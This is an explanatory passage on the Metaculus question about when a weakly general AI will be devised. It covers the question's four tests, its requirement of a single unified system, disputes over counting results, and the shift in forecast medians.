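- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
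- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified"; for example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or name objects in the game while it plays. This condition excludes a collection of specialised programs, so a narrow system is less likely to pass. The condition was probably harder to meet in 2020 than it is now, when a single language model can answer questions in many fields and explain its reasoning.

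The condition also affects how to count results. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tests met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. These are three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass every test, although a newer model might well pass all three. AGI Society applies the same principle to a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra helped verify it, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do.

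*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can keep changing the questions to find a weakness, which makes preparation less effective. But if Mollick is right, AI passed that test before it met the conditions for a video game.

The limits on SAT exams and hours of play are sensible attempts to control prior knowledge and experience, but the SAT limit works less well. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't count them. Playing time is easy to measure, though a language model may have read guides to the game before it starts. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, less than a hundredth of the time the original question allows, so it requires much faster learning.

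If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how these judges would interpret the rules and whether anyone will run the tests.

In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By June 2026, the median had moved 14 months later, to June 2028, while AI systems were improving quickly on many other tests. In a later forecast, the median was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median date alone doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds about AI or noticed that nobody was trying to meet the conditions for the Atari game.
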